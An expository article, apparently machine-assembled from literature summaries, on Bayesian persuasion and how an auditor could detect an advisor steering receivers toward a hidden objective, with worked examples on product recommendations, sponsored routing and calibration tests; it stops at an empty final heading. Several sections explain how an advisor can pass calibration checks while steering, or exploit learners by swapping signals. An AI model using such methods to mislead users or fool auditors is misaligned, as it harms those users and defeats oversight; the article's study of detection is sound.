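# Detecting a Hidden Steering Objective from the Signals an Advisor Sends to Many Agents

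## The advisor, the receivers and the auditor

People and programs often act on information from an advisor that knows more than they do, as when an investor listens to a broker, an employer reads a school's grades, or a driver follows a routing service. The advisor can change what its listeners do without telling them anything false, because it chooses what to reveal and to whom. Economists call the study of this choice Bayesian persuasion or information design. Someone trying to detect a hidden steering objective studies the same choice from outside, using some record of the signals and what followed them to infer whether the advisor chose the signals to raise a quantity it never declared, and if so, which one.

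The *advisor* (economists call it the sender, or the information designer) has access to a fact about the world, called the *state*. The *receivers* do not know the state; they get signals from the advisor and act. The *auditor* observes without taking part. The advisor may have a *declared objective*, such as helping customers choose well, and a *hidden objective*, such as selling as much as possible. *Steering* means choosing signals to advance the hidden objective.

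An advisor can steer even fully rational receivers. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) gives the example of a school that can improve its students' job outcomes by issuing only coarse grades, even when every employer is fully rational and knows exactly how the school grades.

### The order of events

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) sets out the standard model with one advisor and one receiver. With several receivers, events happen in this order.

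1. The advisor fixes a *signalling scheme*, a rule that gives the probability of each signal in each state, for each receiver.
2. The receivers learn what the scheme is.
3. Chance draws the state from the *prior*, the probabilities that everyone holds before any signal arrives.
4. The scheme produces the signals.
5. Each receiver sees its own signal and revises its prior into a *posterior* by Bayes' rule.
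6. Each receiver takes the action that is best for it at that posterior, and outcomes follow.

The advisor usually learns the state before step 4, but the model does not require this. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, point out that the signals only have to depend on the state. For example, a doctor who orders a diagnostic test chooses how precisely it will reveal the patient's condition without knowing what the condition is.

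Write $\mu_0(\omega)$ for the prior probability of state $\omega$ and $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ for the probability that the scheme sends signal $s$ in that state. The posterior in step 5 is then

$$\mu(\omega \mid s) = \frac{\pi(s \mid \omega)\,\mu_0(\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'} \pi(s \mid \omega')\,\mu_0(\omega')}.$$

Dughmi and Xu (2016) stress in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a signal has no meaning apart from this posterior. The words "highly recommended" carry only the information the scheme gives them, so they carry none if the advisor attaches them to everything.

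### A product that is good three times in ten

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.3 and bad with probability 0.7. A receiver who buys a good one gains 1, a receiver who buys a bad one loses 1, and a receiver who does not buy gets 0. It therefore buys if its posterior that the product is good is at least 0.5. That number is its *threshold*. (At exactly 0.5 the receiver is indifferent, and the model assumes that it buys. An advisor that did not trust this convention could stay a hair on the safe side and lose almost nothing.)

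Without advice, the receiver never buys, since 0.3 is below 0.5. If the advisor always discloses the state, the receiver buys in 30 percent of cases.

Now let the advisor care only about sales. It recommends every good product, and it also recommends a fraction $q$ of the bad ones. A receiver who sees a recommendation holds the posterior

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7q},$$

which stays at or above 0.5 as long as $q$ is at most 3/7. So the advisor sets $q = 3/7$. Out of 1,000 products it recommends all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. Receivers buy in 60 percent of cases, and the recommendation is right half the time. These are the numbers of Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example, in which a prosecutor designs an investigation and a judge, who knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent, convicts 60 percent of them.

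No scheme sells more, because posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, must average to the prior. If receivers buy in a share $x$ of cases and hold a posterior of at least 0.5 whenever they do, then $0.5x$ cannot exceed the prior of 0.3, so $x$ cannot exceed 0.6. For a prior $p$ and a higher threshold $t$, the ceiling is $p/t$. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove the converse, that for any distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signalling scheme produces it, so Bayes' rule puts no other limit on the advisor.

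| Scheme | Products recommended | Recommended products that are good | Products bought | Receiver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | – | 0% | 0 |
| Recommend everything | 100% | 30% | 0% | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 100% | 30% | 0.3 |
| All good products and 3/7 of the bad | 60% | 50% | 60% | 0 |

As the last column shows, the receiver ends up exactly where it would have been with no advisor under the sales-maximizing scheme, because it gains 1 on 300 products and loses 1 on another 300. It does learn that the 400 products without a recommendation are certainly bad, but it would not have bought those anyway. It therefore loses the whole 0.3 per product that it would gain under full disclosure.

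Both halves of this pattern hold well beyond the example. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that under an optimal scheme, a receiver who takes the action the advisor likes least is certain that it is right. They also show that under such a scheme, given mild conditions, a receiver who takes an action the advisor likes more is only just willing to take it. They describe a car salesman who tells some buyers that a car is not for them. This frankness makes him more credible to the remaining customers, ideally just enough that they buy.

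### What the receivers know, and what holds the advisor to its scheme

The model lets the advisor *commit*, meaning that it fixes the scheme in step 1 and cannot depart from it in step 4. Without commitment, an advisor that saw a bad product would still gain by recommending it. Receivers would expect this, so recommendations would carry no information and sales would fall to zero.

Law or procedure can enforce commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples include prosecutors who must disclose evidence favourable to the accused and drug companies that must register a trial's design before it starts. Dughmi and Xu add that repetition can support commitment, since an advisor with a long future has its credibility to protect. Where commitment fails, what the advisor would earn with it is still an upper bound, because no other form of communication earns the advisor more. In the product example,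 60 percent is therefore the most that any advisor could sell to receivers who reason correctly. Kamenica also reports a result by Lipnowski and colleagues that if an advisor has only a small chance of being able to alter a signal after the fact, its loss is also small, under one added condition.

Step 2 assumes that the receivers know the scheme, but the advisor can still hide its motive, because Bayes' rule uses the probabilities $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ and not the advisor's reasons for choosing them. In the original example, the judge knows that the prosecutor wants convictions and still convicts 60 percent of defendants. A judge who took the prosecutor for a neutral investigator, but knew the same error rates, would do the same. A receiver can learn those rates from experience, by noticing that about half of the recommended products turn out well. The receivers need an accurate estimate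 of how often the advice is right, which is also what a test of *calibration* checks (whether events forecast with probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases).

Receivers who get this wrong are easier to exploit. If they believe every recommendation, the advisor can recommend and sell every product, and they lose an average of 0.4 on each. That cannot happen in the model, where a receiver never does worse on average than it would without advice, so Kamenica and Gentzkow take systematic harm to receivers as a hint that the receivers' rationality is limited.

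The shared prior is also an assumption. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who, unlike the experienced judge, does not know how common guilt is. In the product example, an advisor in that position could not be sure that 3/7 was the right fraction.

### Why a signal is as good as a recommendation

Real advisors send star ratings, rankings and paragraphs of text rather than a bare "buy" or "don't buy". To predict actions, though, one can treat any signal as a recommendation of the action it leads to.

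In any scheme, the advisor can replace all the signals after which the receiver buys with the single signal "buy". The receiver then knows only that one of the original signals would have come. Its posterior after "buy" is an average of posteriors that were each at least 0.5, so it is also at least 0.5 and the receiver still buys. The same reasoning applies to the signals after which it does not buy, so every action happens in every state exactly as often as before. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove this for any number of actions, so a search for the advisor's best scheme need only consider recommendations that receivers will follow.

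Bergemann and Morris note that when receivers' payoffs depend on one another's actions, the same signals can support several patterns of behaviour, and the reduction holds only if the advisor can choose the pattern it prefers.

### Public and private signals

Suppose many receivers consider the same product. Under a *public* scheme, they all see the same signal. Under a *private* scheme, each gets its own, and the advisor can make the signals depend on one another. Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, study both schemes for receivers who each choose between two actions and care only about their own choice and the state. Dughmi and Xu observe that private signals both inform and coordinate the receivers.

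If the receivers are alike and the advisor wants only to maximize total sales, it gains nothing from coordinating its signals. It can solve the problem above separately for each receiver and make a sale in 60 percent of cases, whether the signals are public or private. Suppose instead that it wants at least one of two receivers to buy each product, perhaps because a single sale is enough to keep the product on the market. A public recommendation achieves this in at most 60 percent of cases. With private signals, the advisor recommends every good product to both receivers, 3/7 of the bad ones to the first receiver only, and a different 3/7 to the second only. Each receiver faces the same odds as before, so it follows the recommendations it gets. At least one of them now buys in $0.3 + 0.7 \times 6/7 = 0.9$ of cases. Dughmi and Xu show that the advantage of private signals can grow polynomially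 with the size of the problem.

Many real channels are neither fully public nor fully private. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) argues for the public model when the population is large or receivers pass on what they hear. *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (2021) considers a politician who speaks through several media outlets, where each citizen follows only some of them. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies private signals that can leak from one receiver to another.

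### What the auditor may see

None of these models includes an auditor. What an auditor can infer depends on which parts of the exchange it observes. The product example gives a rough idea of how useful each kind of data is.

- *Signals only.* The auditor counts recommendations on 60 percent of products. If it knows the prior, it can already deduce that at least half of the recommended products are bad, since only 30 percent of all products are good. If it does not know the prior it can deduce nothing, because full disclosure in a market where 60 percent of products are good leaves the same count.
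- *Signals with states.* Now the auditor can estimate the scheme itself: every good product and 3/7 of the bad. It still cannot tell why the advisor errs. An advisor whose only test happens to pass 3/7 of bad products, and who faithfully reports the result, leaves the same record.
- *Actions.* Receivers' choices show where their thresholds lie. The auditor may then notice that recommended products are good exactly as often as receivers require, which a faulty test would match only by luck. Actions together with states also give what Bergemann and Morris call the outcome, the joint distribution of the two.
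- *Receivers' characteristics.* Receivers can differ in their thresholds. For a receiver with a threshold of 0.75, a sales-maximizing advisor with private channels recommends only one bad product in seven. A faulty test has no reason to err less often for cautious customers.
- *Answers to the auditor's own queries.* The auditor can submit a product whose quality it knows, or pose as a cautious customer and then as an easy one, and compare the advice.

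The auditor must first determine whether the advisor has a hidden objective. Bad advice doesn't prove that it has one, as the faulty test shows, and an advisor with a hidden objective can still give good advice. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a lobbyist whose preferred policy is a weighted average of the socially best policy and a fixed target of its own. If the weight on the socially best policy is above one half, the lobbyist does best to disclose everything, however extreme its target, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with its record despite its agenda.

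The second question is which objective the advisor has. The set of outcomes an advisor can bring about depends on the prior and on the receivers' payoffs. It does not depend on what the advisor wants, as Bergemann and Morris show in an investment example of the same form. The objective determines only which outcome the advisor chooses from that set, and advisors with different objectives can choose the same one. An advisor that wants to sell as much as possible recommends all the good products and 3/7 of the bad ones. An advisor that cares only about getting rid of the bad products does the same, because each good product it recommends lets it recommend more bad ones.

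## What separates honest advice from steering

The advisor that recommends every good product and 3/7 of the bad ones seems to be doing something wrong, but it's hard to say what, because it may never have lied and its customers may know its exact error rate. An auditor therefore needs a benchmark that honest advice meets and steering fails, and there are five natural candidates.

1. *No false statement.* The advisor never sends a signal in a state that makes its words false.
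2. *Calibrated statements.* The advisor's probabilities match the observed frequencies. When it gives a range, such as "at least 50 percent", the frequency lies in that range.
3. *Full disclosure.* After the signal, each receiver's posterior is the same as the advisor's own belief, so the advisor has kept back nothing that bears on the state.
4. *The receivers' best scheme.* Of all the schemes open to it, the advisor uses one that gives the receivers the largest average gain, when each of them acts in its own interest.
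5. *The published scheme.* For every signal $s$ and state $\omega$, the probability $\pi(s \mid \omega)$ that the advisor uses is the one it published.

### The product example under each benchmark

The sales-maximizing scheme gives the same recommendation to 300 good products and 300 bad ones. If "recommended" means "this product is good", half of the recommendations are false. If it means "at least 50 percent likely to be good", no single bad product makes it false, so the scheme passes. But this test is very weak, because an advisor who called the same products "90 percent likely to be good" would also pass.

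A calibration check detects that exaggeration, since only half of the recommended products are good. It does not detect the sales-maximizing advisor, whose "at least 50 percent" is accurate. Any scheme passes if the advisor labels each signal with the posterior it produces. An advisor who says "30 percent" about every product can be perfectly calibrated but useless. An advisor can also fail the check without any bad intent, as when a doctor is sincerely overconfident.

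The scheme fails the full-disclosure benchmark because the advisor knows which 300 recommended products are bad and its customers do not. But an auditor has to know what the advisor knew to apply this benchmark, because the advisor with the faulty test leaves the same record even though it disclosed everything it knew.

The scheme also fails the benchmark of the receivers' best scheme, since customers would do better under full disclosure. It passes the benchmark of the published scheme if the advisor announced that it recommends 3/7 of the bad products, but its customers still gain nothing.

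### Why a benevolent advisor also withholds

With a single receiver, full disclosure is always one of the best schemes for the receiver, who can ignore any information that isn't useful. But when receivers affect one another, more information can leave them worse off. *Hardness Results for Signaling in Bayesian Zero-Sum and Network Routing Games* (Bhaskar, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) traces this observation to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, writing in 1971.

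For example, *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, by Das, Kamenica and Mirka, studies drivers who choose between two roads. One is a highway with room for everyone, but construction slows it down half the time. The other is a side road that never has construction but gets slower as more drivers use it. If one unit in their model stands for an hour of delay, the highway adds no delay on a clear day and 60 minutes on a slow day. The side road adds $20 + 120s$ minutes, where $s$ is the share of drivers on it.

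Suppose a navigation service tells everyone the state of the highway. On clear days all drivers take the highway and lose no time. On slow days drivers move to the side road until it is as bad as the highway, which happens when a third of them are on the side road. Everyone then loses 60 minutes, so the average over all days is 30 minutes.

The drivers who moved to the side road have gained nothing, because they slowed each other down. A planner who could give orders would send only one driver in six to the side road on slow days. Those drivers would lose 40 minutes and the rest would still lose 60, which would bring the average loss over all days down to about 28.3 minutes.

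The service can get the same result with private advice. On clear days it recommends the highway to everyone. On slow days it recommends the side road to a random sixth of the drivers and the highway to the rest. Following this advice is in every driver's interest:

- A driver who hears "side road" can infer that the highway is slow, and prefers a delay of 40 minutes to one of 60.
- A driver who hears "highway" holds a posterior of 5/11 that it is slow. The expected delay is about 27 minutes on the highway and 29 on the side road.

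So telling everyone everything raises every driver's expected delay from 28.3 minutes to 30. A vaguer public announcement would not help. Das and colleagues show that every public signal in this network, including silence, leads to an average delay of 30 minutes.

On slow days, the benevolent service sends five drivers in six onto the highway without telling them it is slow, even though any one of them would have saved about 20 minutes by taking the side road. An auditor looking at one such driver's log would see the service recommend a road it knew was slower.

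A service may also disclose everything for purely commercial reasons. Das and colleagues point out that a rival could attract these drivers by telling them more, since each driver gains by knowing more than the others, even though all of them are worse off once everyone knows.

### How far the excuse of congestion goes

A service that withholds information for a worse reason could also claim to be preventing congestion, but the possible benefit is limited. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that when delays rise linearly with traffic, average travel time under full disclosure is at most 4/3 of what the best scheme achieves, so withholding can reduce it by at most a quarter. The actual saving may be far smaller. *Information Design for Congestion Games with Unknown Demand* (2023) compares schemes on several road networks, with 40 instances of each, and finds full disclosure optimal in most cases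 and only marginally worse in the others.

This gives the auditor a one-sided test. A service that wanted to minimize average delay could always choose full disclosure. If its drivers face longer delays on average than they would under full disclosure, the service is either incompetent or withholding information for some reason other than reducing congestion.

The test has to average over all kinds of days. Das and colleagues study a network with two outer routes and a free bridge between them, where congestion is either mild or heavy. Under full disclosure, every driver's cost is 2 in both states. The best private advice lowers the average to about 1.90, but their solution implies costs of about 1.66 to 1.83 when congestion is mild and 2.08 to 2.15 when it is heavy. An auditor who saw only the heavy days would find every driver worse off than under full disclosure, even though the advice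 minimizes their average cost.

A benevolent advisor with no hidden objective can also fall short of the ideal traffic pattern. Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, call a scheme *obedient* if no driver gains by ignoring its recommendation. In their two-road example, traffic adds to a fixed delay on each road. The fixed delay is 2 on one road and either $9/5 + x$ or $9/5 - x$, with equal probability, on the other. The obedience condition implies that private advice can produce the ideal pattern only if $x$ is at least 3/5. With less uncertainty, too many drivers would refuse to take the road they expect to be slower. Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, in *Strategic Information Provision in Routing Games*, similarly conclude that private advice can achieve the efficient outcome when uncertainty is large relative to the expected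 difference between the roads.

Telling users more than they knew before doesn't rule out steering either. In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) study networks in which drivers who learn of an additional route can end up worse off.

### A sponsor beside the road

In *What If Your Autonomous Car Keeps Routing You Past Krispy Kreme?*, Lin imagines a self-driving car that takes a new route past a doughnut shop and then asks its passenger, a known impulse buyer, whether to stop. Suppose the navigation service in the two-road example has a secret sponsor that pays for every driver who passes its shop. Suppose also that drivers know how often each recommendation turns out well, so the service can only give advice worth following.

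If the shop is on the highway, the service wants as few drivers as possible on the side road. It can't recommend the highway to everyone on slow days, because drivers would then do better to ignore it, so it has to send at least about 14.0 percent to the side road. If the shop is on the side road, the service does best by sending about 29.8 percent of drivers there on slow days and another 4.8 percent on clear days, when those drivers needlessly lose 26 minutes.

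| Scheme | Drivers on side road, clear days | Drivers on side road, slow days | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 8.3% | 8.3% | 30.0 min |
| Full disclosure | 0% | 33.3% | 30.0 min |
| Best for the drivers | 0% | 16.7% | 28.3 min |
| Best for a sponsor on the highway | 0% | 14.0% | 28.4 min |
| Best for a sponsor on the side road | 4.8% | 29.8% | 30.0 min |

The service with a sponsor on the highway is steering drivers, but they lose less than three seconds on average compared with the scheme that is best for them, and they are better off than under full disclosure. The sponsored service withholds the same kind of information as the benevolent one, in almost the same amounts.

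The sponsor on the side road gets all the benefit of the advice, much as the seller did in the product example. But this sponsor would do nearly as well under full disclosure, which brings 16.7 percent of drivers past its shop on average, compared with 17.3 percent under the scheme designed for it. A service could therefore disclose everything to every driver in order to benefit the sponsor.

None of this applies to a sponsor that the service discloses. TechSpot reports that Google Maps shows stops labeled "sponsored" during navigation, a feature Google calls promoted pins. Drivers can see from the label why the stop is on the screen, but the label would not reveal any payment that influenced the choice of route.

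### An undeclared objective and a broken promise

So far the sponsored service has used a scheme whose error rates drivers know. An advisor can also publish one scheme and use another. Rubinstein (2019), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, models such an advisor as a *dishonest signaler* and gives the example of a mechanic who inspects used cars. The mechanic promises to report any problem he finds in a one-hour inspection, but he secretly favours the seller and reports that every car is in excellent condition.

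Formally, there is an alleged scheme and a real one. The real scheme produces the signal, but the buyer and the seller update their beliefs as if the alleged scheme had produced it. They then act on those beliefs, and the true state determines what they get. The real scheme may use only signals that the alleged one could also have produced. Honest signalling is the special case in which the two schemes are the same. (Rubinstein's main results concern how hard the best pair of schemes is to compute.)

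In the product example, one advisor could promise to recommend only good products and then recommend every product, good or bad, to customers who believe the promise. Another could publish the 3/7 rate and keep to it. Both want sales and neither has said so, but only the first has departed from its published scheme.

An auditor needs different evidence for the two wrongs. To detect a departure, it compares the advisor's record with the published probabilities. If the advisor promised to recommend none of the bad products but recommended all 700, the auditor can establish the breach without considering motive. The same comparison would reveal no breach by the advisor who published 3/7, because its conduct matches its promise. To judge that advisor, the auditor has to work out why it chose 3/7.

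Receivers can also protect themselves more easily against a departure from the published scheme than against the scheme itself. Rubinstein notes that his model works only if the parties believe the signaler, and he expects that they would eventually stop believing the signaler in an endlessly repeated game. Customers who keep track of their purchases will notice that 70 percent of the "good" products are bad. Keeping track does not help them against the published 3/7 scheme, since they would only confirm a rate they already know.

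A departure does not prove a hidden objective either. If a software error makes a rating service skip one of its published checks, the service has broken its promise without trying to achieve anything by it.

### A working definition

Steering means choosing signals to advance a hidden objective, and none of the five benchmarks can replace that definition. It depends on the purpose of the scheme, so withholding information does not by itself prove steering. For example, the benevolent navigation service withholds information without steering, while a service would be steering if it disclosed everything to please a sponsor on the side road.

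The benchmarks can still supply evidence. If an advisor fails one, the auditor can ask which declared objective would explain the failure. Congestion sometimes explains it, but in the two-road network an average delay above 30 minutes would rule that explanation out. Such a delay would also suggest that drivers are mistaken about the scheme, because anyone can ignore the service, always take the highway and lose 30 minutes on average.

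The sponsor on the highway is much harder to detect. The auditor would have to notice that 14.0 percent of drivers take the side road on slow days, while the scheme that is best for drivers would send 16.7 percent there. Even then, a well-meaning service that slightly underestimated the side road's capacity could have chosen the same split.

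## Checking whether the forecasts come true

The calibration test is the simplest check on an advisor and needs only the advisor's forecasts and the actual outcomes. The auditor doesn't need to know the advisor's reasons, its private information or the receivers' payoffs.

Take an event that either happens or doesn't, such as rain. Over $T$ days, let $n(f)$ be the number of days on which the advisor announced probability $f$, and let $\bar a(f)$ be the share of those days on which it rained. The calibration error is

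$$K_T = \sum_f \frac{n(f)}{T}\,\bigl|\bar a(f) - f\bigr|,$$

and the advisor passes if $K_T$ is no larger than some tolerance $\varepsilon_T$. Each forecast counts in proportion to how often the advisor used it.

Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, illustrate the test with ten days of weather and a tolerance of 0.1. Each day has an 80 percent chance of being like the day before, so an honest forecaster who knows this announces an 80 percent chance of rain after a wet day and 20 percent after a dry one. A second forecaster blurs these numbers to 60 and 40 percent, and a third exaggerates them to 100 and 0 percent.

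| Forecasts | Rain after the higher forecast | Rain after the lower forecast | Calibration error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful (80% and 20%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | 0 | Pass |
| Blurred (60% and 40%) | 3 days of 5 | 2 days of 5 | 0 | Pass |
| Extreme (100% and 0%) | 4 days of 5 | 1 day of 5 | 0.2 | Fail |

### Which forecasts can pass in the long run

The blurred forecasts pass because they are averages of truthful ones. Jain and Perchet prove that the forecasts that can pass in the long run are exactly the *mean-preserving contractions* of the truthful ones. To pass, the advisor can merge truthful forecasts into their averages, in any proportions, but can't alter them in any other way.

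In the weather example, the advisor announces "60 percent" on two thirds of the days when the true chance is 80 percent and on one third of the days when it is 20 percent. It announces "40 percent" on all other days. The extreme forecasts must fail eventually, because no mixture of 80 percent and 20 percent days averages 100 percent.

Only mergers of truthful forecasts pass the calibration test. Over a long record, the share of rainy days among those when the advisor said "60 percent" approaches the average true probability of rain on those days, by the law of large numbers. If the forecast is calibrated, that average must be 60 percent, so the forecast is a merger of truthful ones.

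To see why every merger passes, write $C(p)$ for the long-run share of days on which the truthful forecast is $p$, and $\pi(f \mid p)$ for the probability that the advisor announces $f$ on such a day. A merger is a choice of these probabilities for which

$$\sum_p C(p)\,\pi(f \mid p)\,(p - f) = 0 \quad \text{for every } f.$$

If the advisor draws its announcement at random each day according to $\pi$, the same law of large numbers makes the announced numbers come true.

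The lemma requires the weather to be *stationary* (its statistical pattern does not change over time) and *ergodic* (every long record shows the same frequencies). Otherwise $C(p)$ might not exist. Jain and Perchet also assume that the truthful forecast takes only finitely many values.

### What the advisor earns while passing

Suppose the forecaster sells umbrellas, and customers buy one whenever the forecast chance of rain is at least 60 percent. The true chance is 80 percent on half of all days and 20 percent on the other half, so truthful forecasts lead to sales on half of all days. If the forecaster instead announces "60 percent" on every 80 percent day and on half of the 20 percent days, umbrellas sell on three days out of four. It rains on 60 percent of the days with that forecast, so the forecaster still passes the test.

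Jain and Perchet's main theorem is that an informed advisor's best long-run payoff under the test is the same as in the persuasion model, where it can use everything it knows and commit to a signaling rule. In the product example, the truthful forecasts are 100 and 0 percent, but the seller can label the products it recommends "50 percent" and the rest "0 percent", pass the test, and sell as many as before.

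The test therefore replaces the commitment assumed in the standard model. It also requires much less of the receivers, who need neither a prior nor knowledge of the scheme. They accept each forecast as stated as long as the advisor's record passes the test.

The lemma implies that the advisor can earn this much, since the best signalling scheme is a merger and the advisor can carry it out day by day. The proof that it can't earn more has two steps. First, while the advisor passes, receivers act on its forecasts as stated, so its average payoff depends on the mix of forecasts, and that mix must be a merger of truthful ones. Second, the advisor might sometimes fail on purpose, letting unfavourable states fall in the periods when nobody is listening, which would leave a more favourable mix for the rest. Jain and Perchet show that any such gain is at most proportional to the frequency of failures.

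They therefore assume that each period of failure carries a penalty of more than $(1+\sqrt{2})L$, where $L$ bounds the size of the advisor's payoffs from any action. With a small penalty, an advisor might prefer to be uncalibrated. They also let the tolerance shrink to zero over time, but slowly enough that honest advisors seldom fail. With a fixed tolerance of 0.1, a truthful forecaster who said 80 percent would fail after the first day whatever the weather, because the forecast would be off by either 0.2 or 0.8.

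A forecast that groups together days with different true chances can be far off on a particular day. Jain and Perchet describe a financial platform that forecasts whether the market is in a high or low state, where each day's state has a 95 percent chance of repeating the last. Precise forecasts improve the platform's reputation, but vague ones keep users on the site longer while they look for more information. For some weights on these two goals, the platform does best to announce a 15 or 85 percent chance of a high state when it knows the true chances are 5 and 95 percent. To keep these forecasts calibrated, it has to announce "15 percent" on one in nine of the days when it knows the chance is 95 percent. An auditor who could see the platform's internal estimates would spot this at once, but one who had only the forecasts and outcomes would find the forecasts perfectly calibrated.

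### Passing without knowing anything

A good record doesn't even show that the advisor knows anything. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make its calibration error as small as it likes, whatever the weather does, if it can randomize its forecasts. It has to randomize because predictable forecasts can fail badly. The weather could be dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50 percent or more and wet whenever it was less, and every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 points.

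*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that many editors rejected Foster and Vohra's paper, saying the result "cannot be true", and that it was published seven years after the technical report.

Hart's own proof treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a "rainmaker" who chooses the weather to ruin the forecasts. A forecaster who knew the rainmaker's strategy would know the chance of rain each day and could announce it, rounded to a grid. The forecaster therefore has a well-calibrated reply to every rainmaker strategy. Because the game has finitely many strategies, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a single randomized forecasting strategy guarantees the same level of calibration against every rainmaker.

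Hart shows that $N^3$ days are enough to guarantee an expected error of at most $1/N$, so an ignorant forecaster can reduce its expected error to 0.1 in 1,000 days. His proof does not construct the strategy, though other researchers have constructed one. How much computation a forecaster needs to pass more demanding tests is a separate question.

The uninformed advisor passes the test but may gain little from it. Jain and Perchet show that if the state follows a well-behaved Markov chain (one where the next state depends only on a few recent ones), an uninformed advisor can guarantee roughly what it would earn by announcing the long-run average every day. For the umbrella seller, that average is 50 percent, and nobody buys an umbrella at that forecast. The seller's extra sales came from knowing which days to merge, which an uninformed seller doesn't know.

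### Measuring how informative the forecasts are

Since anyone can pass a calibration test, Foster and Hart (2023) argue in *Calibeating* that expertise should be judged by the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none). This score is the sum of two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration score} + \text{refinement score}.$$

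The calibration score averages the squared gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies. The refinement score measures how much the outcomes vary among days that share a forecast, so a lower score means more informative forecasts. In Foster and Hart's example, wet and dry days alternate. One forecaster correctly announces a 100 percent chance of rain on wet days and 0 percent on dry days, while another announces 50 percent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their refinement scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

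Over the ten days of weather, the extreme forecasts fail the calibration test but have a better Brier score than the blurred forecasts, which pass it. The extreme forecasts score 0.20, with 0.04 from calibration and 0.16 from refinement. The blurred forecasts score 0.24 and the truthful ones 0.16, in both cases entirely from refinement.

Listeners can also correct for exaggeration. After a while they will notice that "100 percent" means 80 percent, and can recover the truthful forecast. Foster and Hart's simplest procedure makes this correction by replacing each forecast with the average outcome so far on days when the forecaster said the same thing. It can't undo the blurring, because days with different chances of rain now get the same forecast.

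An auditor could therefore add a refinement score to the calibration test. But a high score doesn't establish steering, since an honest forecaster with poor instruments would also score 0.24. To use the score as evidence, the auditor has to know how well the advisor could have forecast, perhaps by scoring a rival with access to the same data.

Even then, the comparison can depend on the decision at stake. In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that forecasts which are calibrated under squared error are calibrated under every bounded *proper* scoring rule, meaning a rule under which a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by announcing the true probability. Comparisons of refinement don't always carry over, because one set of forecasts can do at least as well as another under squared error and worse under a different rule, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Every decision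 problem generates its own proper scoring rule, so a merger that hardly matters to one receiver may matter a great deal to another.

The same paper shows that if the auditor computes the calibration error using a receiver's own payoffs as the scoring rule, the result equals the receiver's *regret*, which is how much more the receiver could have gained by responding to each forecast with some other fixed action. A receiver who acts on calibrated forecasts therefore has no regret in the long run. Buyers of the products labelled "50 percent" gain nothing on average, but no other response to that label would have earned them more.

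### What a tolerance for error adds

Any test on a finite record has to tolerate some error, and an advisor can deliberately make its forecasts wrong by up to that amount. In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) give the advisor an error budget and assume that receivers trust its forecasts as long as the error stays within the budget. They measure the error as the expected absolute gap between the forecast and the true frequency.

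In the product example, suppose the budget is 0.05. The seller can now label 700 products "50 percent", although only 300 of them, about 43 percent, are good. The label is therefore off by about 7 points on 70 percent of all products, which uses the whole budget. Sales rise from 60 to 70 percent. In general, a budget of $\varepsilon$ lets the seller sell a share of $0.6 + 2\varepsilon$ of the products, as long as this is at most 1. Buyers now lose 0.1 per product on average, whereas they broke even under perfect calibration, so they would do better to ignore the advice.

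Feng and Tang work out the best use of the budget for advisors whose payoff depends only on the forecast. Such an advisor overstates high probabilities, understates low ones and reports those in the middle exactly. (Either of the two distorted ranges can be empty. The seller has no reason to distort its "0 percent" label.)

That pattern is too common to identify steering. Feng and Tang note that machine-learning researchers have found neural networks overconfident at one end of the scale and underconfident at the other. They suggest that their result may explain this, if one treats the network's training loss as the advisor's payoff. An auditor who found the pattern in a forecasting model would still have to ask whether ordinary training had produced it.

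Allowing more calibration error doesn't always hurt receivers. Feng and Tang construct an example in which the receiver does better when the advisor picks its best scheme with some error allowed than when it picks its best perfectly calibrated one. So the size of the calibration error isn't a reliable measure of harm.

### Receivers who learn from results

Many receivers never test forecasts and just repeat whatever has worked. Jain and Perchet model them as *mean-based* learners, who almost never choose an action that has clearly earned less than another after the same signal. Several standard learning algorithms behave this way. The advisor can still guarantee its full persuasion payoff against such receivers, and it can sometimes earn more by building a habit in them and then exploiting it.

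In Jain and Perchet's example, the true chance of rain is again 80 percent on half the days and 20 percent on the other half, and the advisor sends one of two signals, "low" or "high". The receiver has four actions, each suited to a quarter of the probability scale. The advisor always earns 2 from the first and last actions. It earns 4 from the second if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and 4 from the third if it stays dry and 0 if it rains.

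1. For the first half of the game, the advisor says "low" on 20 percent days and "high" on 80 percent days. The receiver learns to respond with the first and last actions, and the advisor averages 2, which is also the most it could earn with calibrated forecasts.
2. It then swaps the two signals. In the receiver's record, the frequency of rain after "low" starts to climb from 20 percent towards 50.
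3. Once that frequency passes 25 percent, the receiver switches to the second action. It is now taking this action on days when the true chance of rain is 80 percent, so the advisor earns 3.2 on average. After "high", the mirror image happens.

The advisor averages 34/11 in the second half and 28/11, or about 2.5, overall.

An auditor who pooled the whole record would find that rain followed each signal about half the time, as though the signals carried no information. Splitting the record by date would reveal the swap, with rain following "low" 20 percent of the time in the first half and 80 percent in the second. A fixed numerical forecast would also have exposed the swap, which went undetected because "low" doesn't commit the advisor to any number.

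### Counting messages

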